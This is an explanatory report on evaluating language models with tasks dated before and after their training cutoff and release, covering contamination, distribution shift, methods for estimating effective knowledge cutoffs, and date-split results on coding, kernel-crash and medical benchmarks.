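# Testing language models on tasks from before and after their training cutoff and release

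## Training cutoff, release date and task date

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write software or forecast events. Evaluators test them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and report the share of tasks each model gets right. Developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. A high score can therefore mean that a model can do the tasks or that the answers were in its training text. To tell which, evaluators compare the date of each task with the date the model's training text ends and the date its developer released it.

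Suppose two models each answer 92 of 100 questions correctly. Model A works out all 92, while Model B works out only 40 and gets another 52 right because its training text contained those questions and their answers. Both score 92%, so the scores don't distinguish them, but on 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, A would get about 92 and B about 40. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students with the same exam mark, one of whom had the answer key beforehand. It adds that the examiner's job is harder in machine learning because outsiders cannot inspect what was in a model's training text. Evaluators therefore look for questions whose answers cannot have been in that text, and the most obvious choice is questions whose answers did not yet exist when the training text ended.

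### Three dates

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no text entered its training data. The release date is the day the developer first lets the public use the model. The task date is the day a task's answer first became knowable.

Developers differ in how they report training cutoffs. Anthropic publishes two dates for each Claude model: a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is fullest, and a "training data cutoff". *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for that model, gives June 2026 for both. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025 and the training data ends in July 2025. This report uses the training data cutoff as the training cutoff. The reliable date is closer to an effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a given subject actually ends, which testers have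 to find by questioning the model. Some other developers state no date. *LiveOption* (2026), which tested eight models on option trading, found no official cutoff for four of them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a field for the latest month in which a developer collected training data.

Task dates can be wrong too, usually because evaluators use the date that is easiest to find. One evaluation framework in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sorts programming tasks by the date their code repository was created. The repository may be years older than the bug report that became the task, so a new task can be misclassified as an old one. Mistaking an old task for a new one does more harm. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), an audit of model forecasts about cancer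 trials, points out that the day a registry posts a trial's results is not the day the outcome became knowable. An evaluator who uses the posting date can therefore treat an old outcome as new.

### Three labels, and one model as an example

A pre-deployment task has a task date before the model's release. A deployment-era task has a task date after the release, while the model is in use. A post-cutoff task has a task date after the training cutoff, whether before or after the release, so this label overlaps with the other two. Months usually pass between cutoff and release, and a task from those months is both pre-deployment and post-cutoff.

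For example, OpenAI's developer documentation for the model, *GPT-5.5*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025 and lists a single snapshot (a frozen version of the model) dated 23 April 2026. OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), is also dated 23 April 2026. The table shows where three events fall relative to those dates.

| Event | Task date | Pre-deployment | Post-cutoff | Deployment-era |
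|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | yes | no | no |
| Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect | 24 February 2026 | yes | yes | no |
| Version 3.4 of the same policy appears | 8 July 2026 | no | yes | yes |

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the October launch the same day, including the price of $1 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Such reports were on the web for nearly seven weeks before GPT-5.5's cutoff, so the model may be recalling the price if it gets it right. It may also get it wrong, because a task date before the cutoff means only that the answer could have been in the training text, and a developer may have collected little text from the final weeks before the cutoff.

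The two dates for Anthropic's policy on managing the risks of its models come from Angulo and colleagues. If OpenAI's stated cutoff is right, GPT-5.5's training text contains no account of version 3.0. It could contain earlier versions of the policy and anything people wrote before December about how it might change, and the model might guess well about the new version from these. This knowledge is legitimate, but it becomes outdated, so the model has more recent background for a question about February than for one about July, an effect called recency.

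The February label depends on trusting OpenAI, since nobody outside the company can check the cutoff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a developer may have private access to material before the public does. The July label requires much less trust. OpenAI offers snapshots so that customers can lock in one version of a model, and a version fixed in April cannot contain text from July, even if OpenAI misstated the cutoff. The remaining way for the model to get such text is a search tool, which OpenAI supplies with GPT-5.5. With it switched on, the model could look up all three events during the test, regardless of when it was trained.

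Each label describes a task relative to one model. Claude Fable 5.1 has a training cutoff in June 2026 and came out on 1 September 2026, so for that model the February event is pre-cutoff, while the July event is post-cutoff and pre-deployment. Tasks that are new today will no longer be new to later models trained on them.

Papers in this field use different labels. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests models on operating system kernel crashes, uses only "before cutoff" and "after cutoff". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applies one split to every model it tests. Its "pre-cutoff" questions resolved before the earliest cutoff in the group and its "post-cutoff" questions resolved after the latest, so a question that resolved in between belongs to neither set. "Pre-deployment" is more confusing because it can refer to when a test was run. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations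 of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that 125 of 134 evaluations in the academic literature were pre-deployment, meaning that they were run before release, whatever the age of the tasks. This report uses the definitions above throughout, and "pre-deployment" always describes the date of the task.

Some answers become knowable gradually, so a task can count as post-cutoff even though the training text could have revealed part of its answer. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) tests models on ranking shares by their later returns and counts a forecast as post-cutoff if the period it covers ends after the cutoff. With a twelve-month horizon, that period can begin almost a year before the cutoff, so the training text could have reported most of the return, though not the final figure.

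### Memorisation and generalisation

In testing, memorisation means that a model gets a task right because its training text contained that task or its answer. Generalisation means that it gets the task right by applying something it learned from other text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes memorisation as the information a model holds about one particular dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that produced the data.

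A stricter definition rests on a comparison. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it from earlier work under the name counterfactual memorisation. Train many models on random subsets of a dataset, some of which include an example x and some of which do not, and then compute

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x).

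If models trained with and without an example x do equally well on it, memorising x was not necessary. Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-5.5 with one document missing, and even it is unlikely to do so many times. A date split avoids retraining by using post-cutoff tasks in place of examples left out of training. This is imperfect because those tasks are also newer and may differ from the old ones in other ways.

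Memorisation and generalisation are also hard to separate inside a model. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts the text that models reproduce word for word into three groups: passages that occur many times in the training data, passages that occur rarely, and predictable boilerplate. The boilerplate looks memorised, but a model could produce much of it by generalising from the pattern. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can also generalise from data they first learned by rote. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised data until they reached their capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Beyond that point, they memorised less of the particular data as they began to generalise. Models very often do both at once, like a person who works out 78 × 67 using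 a memorised multiplication table.

### Four routes from training text to a correct answer

A test is contaminated when a model gets information about the answer other than through the ability being tested. A quiz on capital cities tests recall, so a model that remembers the capitals passes it fairly. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination that happens through training by what the training text was about.

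The training text may have contained the item itself, for example when a developer's web crawl picks up a public benchmark. Rewording the item does not remove the problem. In earlier work, training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. The training text may also have contained the item's source. If hospital staff wrote a private genetics benchmark from published case reports, a model may have been trained on those reports. The text may have reported the item's later outcome, so that a model asked to "predict" which gene causes a disease, using evidence from some earlier year, only recalls the discovery. This is also called temporal leakage. Finally, the text may have contained the item's pattern. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, which suggests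 that they learned the template and not the reasoning.

Angulo and colleagues credit date splits with closing the outcome route. A split on the task date, as defined above, also keeps both the item with its answer and any source that gave the answer away out of the training text, because nobody could know the answer before the cutoff. If an evaluator instead goes by the date the question was written, the source route can open again. A genetics question written in 2026 from a 2019 case report would count as new, although GPT-5.5 may well have trained on the report.

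A model can answer a question by using a familiar pattern even if the question was written after its training cutoff and release, because a new question can follow a template that is decades old. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend that, before scoring, evaluators choose a set of changes that don't affect the ability being tested, such as new names and numbers, and then publish the scores on the original and altered versions side by side.

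### Distribution shift

A model can also score lower on newer tasks without any contamination because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the tasks or facts it was trained on and those it is tested on. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of tasks x changes, but the right answer y to any given task stays the same (p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not). In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes.

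User requests are one example of tasks that change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on prompts from the test period with models trained on prompts from another period. The second group lost more often the more months separated their training prompts from the test prompts.

The right answer to a question can change while its wording stays the same. Yang and colleagues give the example "Which team does Messi play for?" A model whose training ended before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although Messi has since moved to Inter Miami. Even a model that remembered its training text perfectly would get the question wrong, because the answer in that text is out of date.

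They also list label shift, a change in the proportions of the different answers. In practice, these kinds of shift tend to occur together. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, when both the vocabulary and the mix of subjects changed.

Ordinary web text changes enough over time to affect how well a model predicts it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three large web collections and measured how well each model predicted text from every other year. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year. The remaining error was smallest between neighbouring years and grew steadily as the gap widened. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after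 their training year than on text from before it, and a model in use is always applied to later text.

### Scoring forecasts

Many dated tasks ask for the probability of an event, so counting right answers is a poor way to score them. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

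A model can therefore have a good AUC but a poor Brier score. In Fezzi's audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached an AUC of 0.767, but its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 of a baseline that gave every trial the same probability. It answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and the Brier score penalizes such answers heavily when they are wrong.

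## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

The labels in the previous section depend on a training cutoff reported by the developer, and many developers report none. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a study of how well models know new Korean words, found published cutoffs for only 12 of the 21 models it checked. Alibaba had published none for the four Qwen models in the study, and LG had published one for EXAONE 4.5 but not for three earlier EXAONE models. Where a date was missing, the study used the month of release. That is a cautious choice, but it can place the cutoff much too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two months after its stated cutoff, while EXAONE 4.5 came out in April 2026, sixteen months after its own.

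A published cutoff date can still be ambiguous. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports two for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and August 2024, depending on the source. This is partly because developers train models in stages. They pretrain a model on an enormous body of general text, then train it further on smaller sets of instructions and example answers, which may contain newer facts. A single date can therefore cover two or more cutoffs. Anthropic publishes separate "reliable" and "training data" dates, acknowledging that a model's knowledge weakens before its training text ends.

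Asking a model when its knowledge ends doesn't help much. When Pęzik and colleagues asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, its answer was September 2021, but they list OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024.

### Comparing versions of the same document

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and estimated the date by measuring how well a model fits successive versions of the same document. Their measure was perplexity:

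perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that appeared often in a model's training data tends to have low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles and downloaded each one as it stood at monthly intervals from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the extreme values and averaged the rest by month. Because perplexities from different models are not comparable, they rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.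 News articles do not have successive versions, so they used 500 New York Times articles from each month up to July 2020 and looked for the month when perplexity began to rise.

The method worked on Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three families of models whose results could be checked because their training dataset, the Pile, is public. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times, and all three families had their lowest perplexity on the March 2020 versions. Their perplexity on New York Times articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web text ends.

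Newer models gave a different result. The RedPajama models had their lowest perplexity on article versions from mid-2019, even though their training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched several training sets, nearly four trillion tokens in all, for passages resembling any version of the articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many pages that haven't been updated since 2016.

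Developers try to remove duplicate pages, but near-duplicates survive. One dataset contained two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. Its makers had deliberately excluded wikipedia.org, but copies came in from other sites. The Pythia models provided a test of this explanation, because a second set was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, including the three deliberate repeats of Wikipedia. In that set, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

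The lowest point of the curve marks the versions that dominate the training text, not necessarily the latest ones. RedPajama's models trained on Wikipedia as of March 2023, but their curve is lowest at 2019. A 2019 minimum therefore does not show that a question from 2022 is new to the model. The method also needs the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

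### Dated questions about the news

Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz estimated where a model's knowledge ends from its answers alone. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. They used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to draft roughly 8,400 questions from the articles, then kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. A question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 meets that standard, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 does not. The final set has about seven questions for each week.

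Each model responded to every question and could write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers against the reference from 0 (no overlap) to 2 (full agreement). On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

The last step is to find dates at which the average score drops. Pęzik and colleagues used the PELT algorithm, which divides the sequence of scores into segments so as to minimise a total. This total is usually the sum of the squared distances between each score and its segment's average, plus a fixed penalty for each break. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, the average without a break is 1 and the squared distances add up to 6. A break after the third score reduces that sum to 0, so PELT inserts one if the penalty is below 6. Researchers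 don't have to choose the number of breaks in advance.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
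| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |

Grok 4 showed the single sharp drop that a simple cutoff would predict. It scored about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, then its score collapsed and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in two steps, averaging 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different stages of training, for example a main round that ended in early 2023 and a more selective update later.

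The break in February 2023 may not mark the end of a main round of training. Eleven of the 35 models have their first break in the same two weeks of that month, and they come from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which are unlikely to have all stopped training together. The questions may have become harder at that point, or less of the later news may have reached the data that all of these companies use. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have no break there, so the answers were available to some developers. The late breaks differ between models, so they are better evidence about each model's own training.

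Guessing and grading errors also affect the dates. A model can guess the answer to some questions, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final. The grader can also reward a plausible wrong answer. For example, a model asked when George Foreman died might get a high grade for replying that he is still alive, which was reasonable given its training text. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model's answers to 252 questions from after its cutoff and found that 7.9% had the top grade and 81.4% had zero. Errors like these could mislead someone who checks only a handful of questions, but the algorithm still found the break.

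Refusals make a cutoff harder to measure, because developers train many models to decline questions about recent events, and a model may decline a question it could have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of questions after its last break, seven months before the cutoff Google states, so its score there could reflect either missing knowledge or caution. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals separately for this reason. Small models tend to answer wrongly instead of refusing. Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions after its break and mostly answered wrongly. Its score was already as low as 0.36 before the break, so it had little room to fall. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored close to zero throughout, and the method found no cutoff for it.

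### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

People keep writing about an event, a word or a piece of software for years after it appears. A model's training data therefore contains fewer mentions of things that appeared shortly before the cutoff than of things that appeared earlier.

Software libraries, packages of code that other programs call, show this well because each version has a date. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or write out a function's parameters from memory. The paper separated stable functions, which were identical in every version, from evolving ones, which developers added, removed or altered.

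Scores on stable functions stayed almost flat from the oldest version to the newest, but scores on evolving functions fell. Models whose cutoff lies within the period the versions cover lost 4.8 points on evolving functions across versions released before the cutoff and a further 8.3 points across those released after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the test, but they still did worse on evolving functions as the versions became newer.

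Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code using each version existed at training time. Many projects stay on old versions for years, so code for a new release builds up slowly. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving functions widened from 7.5 points at the oldest version to 24.8 at the newest. It still widened, from 5.2 to 21.7, when the model could reason at length before answering. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not count the code in the models' training data. The evolving functions in the newest versions may also include more specialised ones that are harder for other reasons.

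When a test is split by date, questions about stable functions can be wrongly labeled as post-cutoff tasks. If a function has not changed in ten versions, the answer appeared many times in the training text, even if the question is about a version released after the cutoff.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring exposure. They assembled 4,271 Korean neologisms, each with the year of its first known use, and asked models to define them. The thirteen commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of words from after. But most of GPT-5's decline came before its September 2024 cutoff. It defined 65% of the web-collected words from 2020, 46% from 2022, 28% from 2024, 23% from 2025 and 24% from 2026. Each year's figure depends on 59 to 183 words, so differences of a few points mean little. In an analysis of five models, each defined only 13% to 30%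 of the words from its own cutoff year.

Older words also had more mentions. In the researchers' collection of 12.8 million documents, words that were at most a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of six documents, while words at least five years old appeared in a median of fourteen. Kim and colleagues fitted age and mentions together to separate their influences. For a given number of mentions, each extra year of age was associated with 3.5 more points of accuracy. For a given age, each step on a logarithmic scale of mentions was associated with 5.5 more points. Because the collection is a stand-in for the real training data, the association with age may partly reflect mentions that the researchers could not count.

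Models correctly defined some words from after their cutoff. Kim and colleagues checked whether imprecise dating explained this by keeping only words first used at least a year after each model's cutoff, and accuracy remained around 10%. A model can work out the meaning of many compounds from their parts. A word may also be older than its first recorded use. In an early check by hand, the researchers found earlier uses for 16 of 100 words, and they then searched more thoroughly.

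How sharp a cutoff looks depends on the task. When the same commercial models had to choose which of four expressions fitted a blank in a sentence, they were 91.1% accurate on words from before the cutoff and 83.3% accurate on words from after it. The sentence supplied most of what they needed, whereas defining a word without context requires having seen it before or guessing well.

### Fit to text written after the cutoff

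These studies test knowledge of particular facts, while a broader approach is to measure how well a model predicts whole documents of different ages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* by using language models to compress files. A model that assigns probability P to a text can store it in about −log₂ P bits, so better prediction gives a smaller file. They reported the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

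The test material ran from January 2017 to November 2023 and included 500 Wikipedia articles in monthly versions, BBC news stories, program code and arXiv papers. Comparing Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 was useful because most of LLaMA's training text dates from 2020 or earlier, while Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022. The two models compressed text about equally well up to 2020, after which LLaMA began to do worse. Llama 2's performance on news held steady until September 2022 and then dropped sharply, while its performance on Wikipedia declined gradually.

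The loss was greater for larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compressed files were about 4% larger for Wikipedia versions from 2023 than for versions from 2017 to 2022. They were 9% larger with the 13-billion-parameter model and 31% larger with the 65-billion-parameter model, going by the rates in the paper (its text says 20%). The largest model had compressed the older versions to under 4% of their size, twice as tightly as the smallest, probably because it had memorised much more of the articles' exact wording, which later edits then changed.

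Li and colleagues also ran an ordinary compression program, gzip, which has no training data and therefore no cutoff. Gzip did about 2% worse on news from 2023 than on earlier news, so the 2023 articles were slightly harder to compress in general, but the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did 10% worse. On arXiv papers, the language models did as well on papers from 2023 as on earlier ones, or slightly better, perhaps because scientific style changes little.

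Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a benchmark called FreshBench along similar lines. They measured bits per character, the same quantity as compressed size in a different unit, at two-month intervals and fitted a straight line:

bits per character in interval i = a × i + b

A positive slope a means that the model fits newer text less well. They also compared each model's fit to text from the six months before its release with its fit to text from three, six, nine and twelve months after. On BBC news the fit tended to worsen with time. On newly written Wikipedia articles it stayed nearly level, because new articles mostly describe old things, as "History of India" from January 2017 does. A model classified 98% of the sampled Wikipedia texts as being about historical matters and 92% of the sampled BBC texts as being about recent ones.

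Models' bits per character on arXiv papers fell sharply around March 2024, meaning that they predicted newer papers better than older ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that researchers had begun to write with ChatGPT, so their prose became more like model output. That would make the papers easier to predict even if the models knew no more about the science.

FreshBench treats a model's release date as its cutoff. This ensures that the "future" text is unseen, but it probably makes the measured decline too small. GPT-5 came out eleven months after its stated cutoff, so for a model like that, the whole six-month baseline would be newer than its training data. FreshBench also asks models to predict events, with questions such as which range a president's approval rating will fall in on a given day. Within the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, newer versions started out more accurate and lost accuracy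 faster.

### Leaving a buffer and probing each subject

An evaluator who splits tasks at the stated cutoff will misclassify some of them. The model may know little about the year before the cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped ten months before its stated cutoff, and GPT-5's knowledge of new words had mostly ended by then. A model may also know about some events after its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a stated cutoff of September 2021, but Pęzik and colleagues found a second drop in April 2022, which suggests that it knew some of the news in between.

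It is therefore safer to exclude tasks from roughly a year before the cutoff to half a year after it, which would cover most of the discrepancies described here. If the comparison must guarantee that the model cannot have seen an answer, the later group of tasks should start at the release date, whatever cutoff the developer states.

The width of the buffer should also depend on the subject, because one model can be current on news, years behind on Wikipedia and unaffected by date on a function that never changes. An evaluator can check this with dated questions of the same type and from the same source as the test questions, but not in the test. The evaluator should count refusals separately and put the same questions to a second model with a much later cutoff, because if both models' scores drop at the same date, the questions are probably the cause. The probe also needs enough questions.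 Seven a week is about 30 a month, and at 50% accuracy a monthly score from 30 questions has a standard error of about nine points. A probe of that size can locate a collapse like Grok 4's but not a gradual decline from one month to the next.

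## Scores on the same benchmark before and after the cutoff

The simplest way to use a cutoff date is to split one benchmark into tasks dated before the model's cutoff and tasks dated after it, then compare the model's scores on the two groups. A drop on the newer tasks isn't necessarily the part of the older score that came from memory, even though all the tasks come from the same source and the same judge grades them. Some studies of this kind found that scores fell after the cutoff, and others found almost no drop. In one study, nearly every model did as well or better on newer material.

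### Programming contests

Programming contests suit this design because every problem has a publication date and an automatic judge. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) tried problems from different parts of 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

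There were only twenty problems in He's test, but GPT-4 solved all ten old ones and none of the ten new ones. If the date made no difference and the model could solve ten of the twenty, the chance that those ten would be exactly the old ones is 1 in 184,756. Many people concluded that GPT-4's coding scores came mostly from memorization. The test was good evidence of this for GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems, but much weaker evidence for other kinds of programming, where a model may be able to rely on more than a partly remembered solution.

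In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied this observation systematically. They treated the cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT models as a natural experiment and measured pass rates on Codeforces and on Project Euler, a site of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Pass rates depended on a problem's release date and on how often it appeared on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Age alone cannot explain the GitHub result, because two problems of the same age can differ greatly in popularity, but popular problems may also be easier. The study encouraged researchers to treat a fall in pass rates at the cutoff as a sign of contamination.

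Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from dated problems published since May 2023 on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so an evaluator can keep only those newer than a given model. When they plotted scores by month, a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems from after August 2023. The fall came mainly from LeetCode, and scores on the other two sites stayed fairly level. A general rise in difficulty would probably have affected all three sites, so the more likely cause was that LeetCode solutions had reached the training text. Many evaluators concluded that a date filter solves this problem, and date filters became common in new benchmarks. Other researchers have since tested that conclusion by rewriting LiveCodeBench problems.

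### Linux kernel crashes

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* applies the design to harder and more realistic work. Its benchmark, Live-kBench, contains 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An automated testing tool found the crashes, and developers fixed them between June 2024 and December 2025. An agent, a model with tools for running commands and editing files, receives a crash report and the kernel's code and tries to write a patch. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, so the researchers compared the 218 bugs fixed by the end of that month with the 316 fixed later.

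They scored each patch in two ways. A patch counted as fixing the crash if the patched kernel survived 25 attempts to trigger it again. It counted as matching the developers' patch if it had the same structure and logic, apart from details such as variable names. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, voted nine times on whether each patch matched, and a patch needed at least five votes to count as a match. On 79 patches that people had already compared by hand, the model agreed with them about 90% of the time.

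| Gemini 3 Pro on Live-kBench | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the crash, average of ten attempts | 77.8% | 72.9% | 5.0 |
| Matched the developers' patch, average of ten attempts | 16.7% | 13.6% | 3.1 |
| Fixed the crash in at least one of ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3.3 |
| Matched the developers' patch in at least one of ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% | 6.8 |

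The paper's headline figure, an advantage of up to 25% on older bugs, is a relative difference from the last row, where 33.0% is about a quarter higher than 26.3%. Matches fell more than fixes in relative terms in every comparison, but in percentage points they did so only when the model had ten attempts.

Matches are probably more sensitive to memory than fixes are. Many different changes stop a crash, including poor ones that merely skip the faulty code. The agent could also run the patched kernel, see whether it still crashed, and revise its patch, so it could fix a bug it had never seen. Matching the developers' patch requires their particular solution, which a model would have learned if the patch was in its training text. Allowing ten attempts increases the difference between the two measures, because it brings the fix rate close to 100% on both groups, leaving little room for a gap,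 and gives the model more chances to reproduce a patch it partly remembers.

The researchers also checked whether the two groups of bugs were similar. Of the 46 parts of the kernel in the earlier group, 38 also appeared in the later group. Patches of one to five lines made up 42% of the earlier group and 47% of the later one, so the later fixes were not longer. But 15% of the later bugs came from parts of the kernel that were absent from the earlier group, while 6% of the earlier bugs came from parts absent from the later group.

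Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar decline, from 67.9% to 61.8% for fixes and from 13.3% to 11.3% for matches. The researchers also used January 2025 as its cutoff, which is Anthropic's "reliable" date, but the model's training data runs to July 2025. The post-cutoff group therefore included bugs fixed in the spring of 2025, whose patches Sonnet 4.5 could have trained on. This would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

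### Questions to doctors

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, tests the widest set of models. It contains 2,756 cases, dated January 2023 onward, from four online communities where doctors answer questions in English or Chinese. For each case, software turned the doctor's advice into a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer identifies the likely cause, and a model checked the tested models' answers against the list. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%.

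Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the whole set. For models without a published cutoff, the researchers used the release date. Kimi-K2 had the largest fall, 3.99%. These figures understate the contrast between old and new cases because the whole set includes the new ones. If a fraction f of the cases is post-cutoff, then

whole-set score − post-cutoff score = (1 − f) × (pre-cutoff score − post-cutoff score)

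If half the cases are post-cutoff, a model that scores two points lower on them than on the whole set scores four points lower on them than on the pre-cutoff cases. The share of post-cutoff cases depends on each model's cutoff, so these drops are not directly comparable between models.

Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. They tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without a search system that supplied medical references. Qwen3-14B scored 15.4% on the whole set, 8.7% on the January cases without references, and 15.5% with them. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8% without references and recovered only to 37.2% with them. They interpret the recovery as evidence that missing knowledge caused part of the decline. That is plausible, but they did not give the models references for the older cases. If references help just as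 much on those cases, the recovery shows only that references improve scores in general.

### Studies that found little or no fall

In *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,000 data science programming tasks adapted from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. To check for memorisation, they compared results on tasks from questions posted before June 2024 with results on tasks from later questions. The share of tasks solved was 3.5 percentage points lower on the later tasks, on average. Eleven models did worse on the later tasks and five did better. The largest fall was 14.7 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The benchmark also measures how fast the correct programs run, and half the models did better on this measure on the later tasks.

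All 16 models had the same dividing date, June 2024, whatever their training cutoffs. GPT-5.4's training data continued well past that date, so its "post-cutoff" group contains questions it could have seen. The oldest models' training ended long before the date, so both of their groups contain questions they could not have seen. For either kind of model, an average near zero is weak evidence against contamination. Gong and colleagues describe the comparison as a sensitivity check.

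*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a time split to check for contamination on 322 contest problems in which a program must obtain hidden information by querying a judge program. An evaluator can learn more from a time split by moving the dividing date from year to year. Scores should drop near the model's cutoff if contamination causes the gap between earlier and later problems, but decline gradually if the problems are getting harder.

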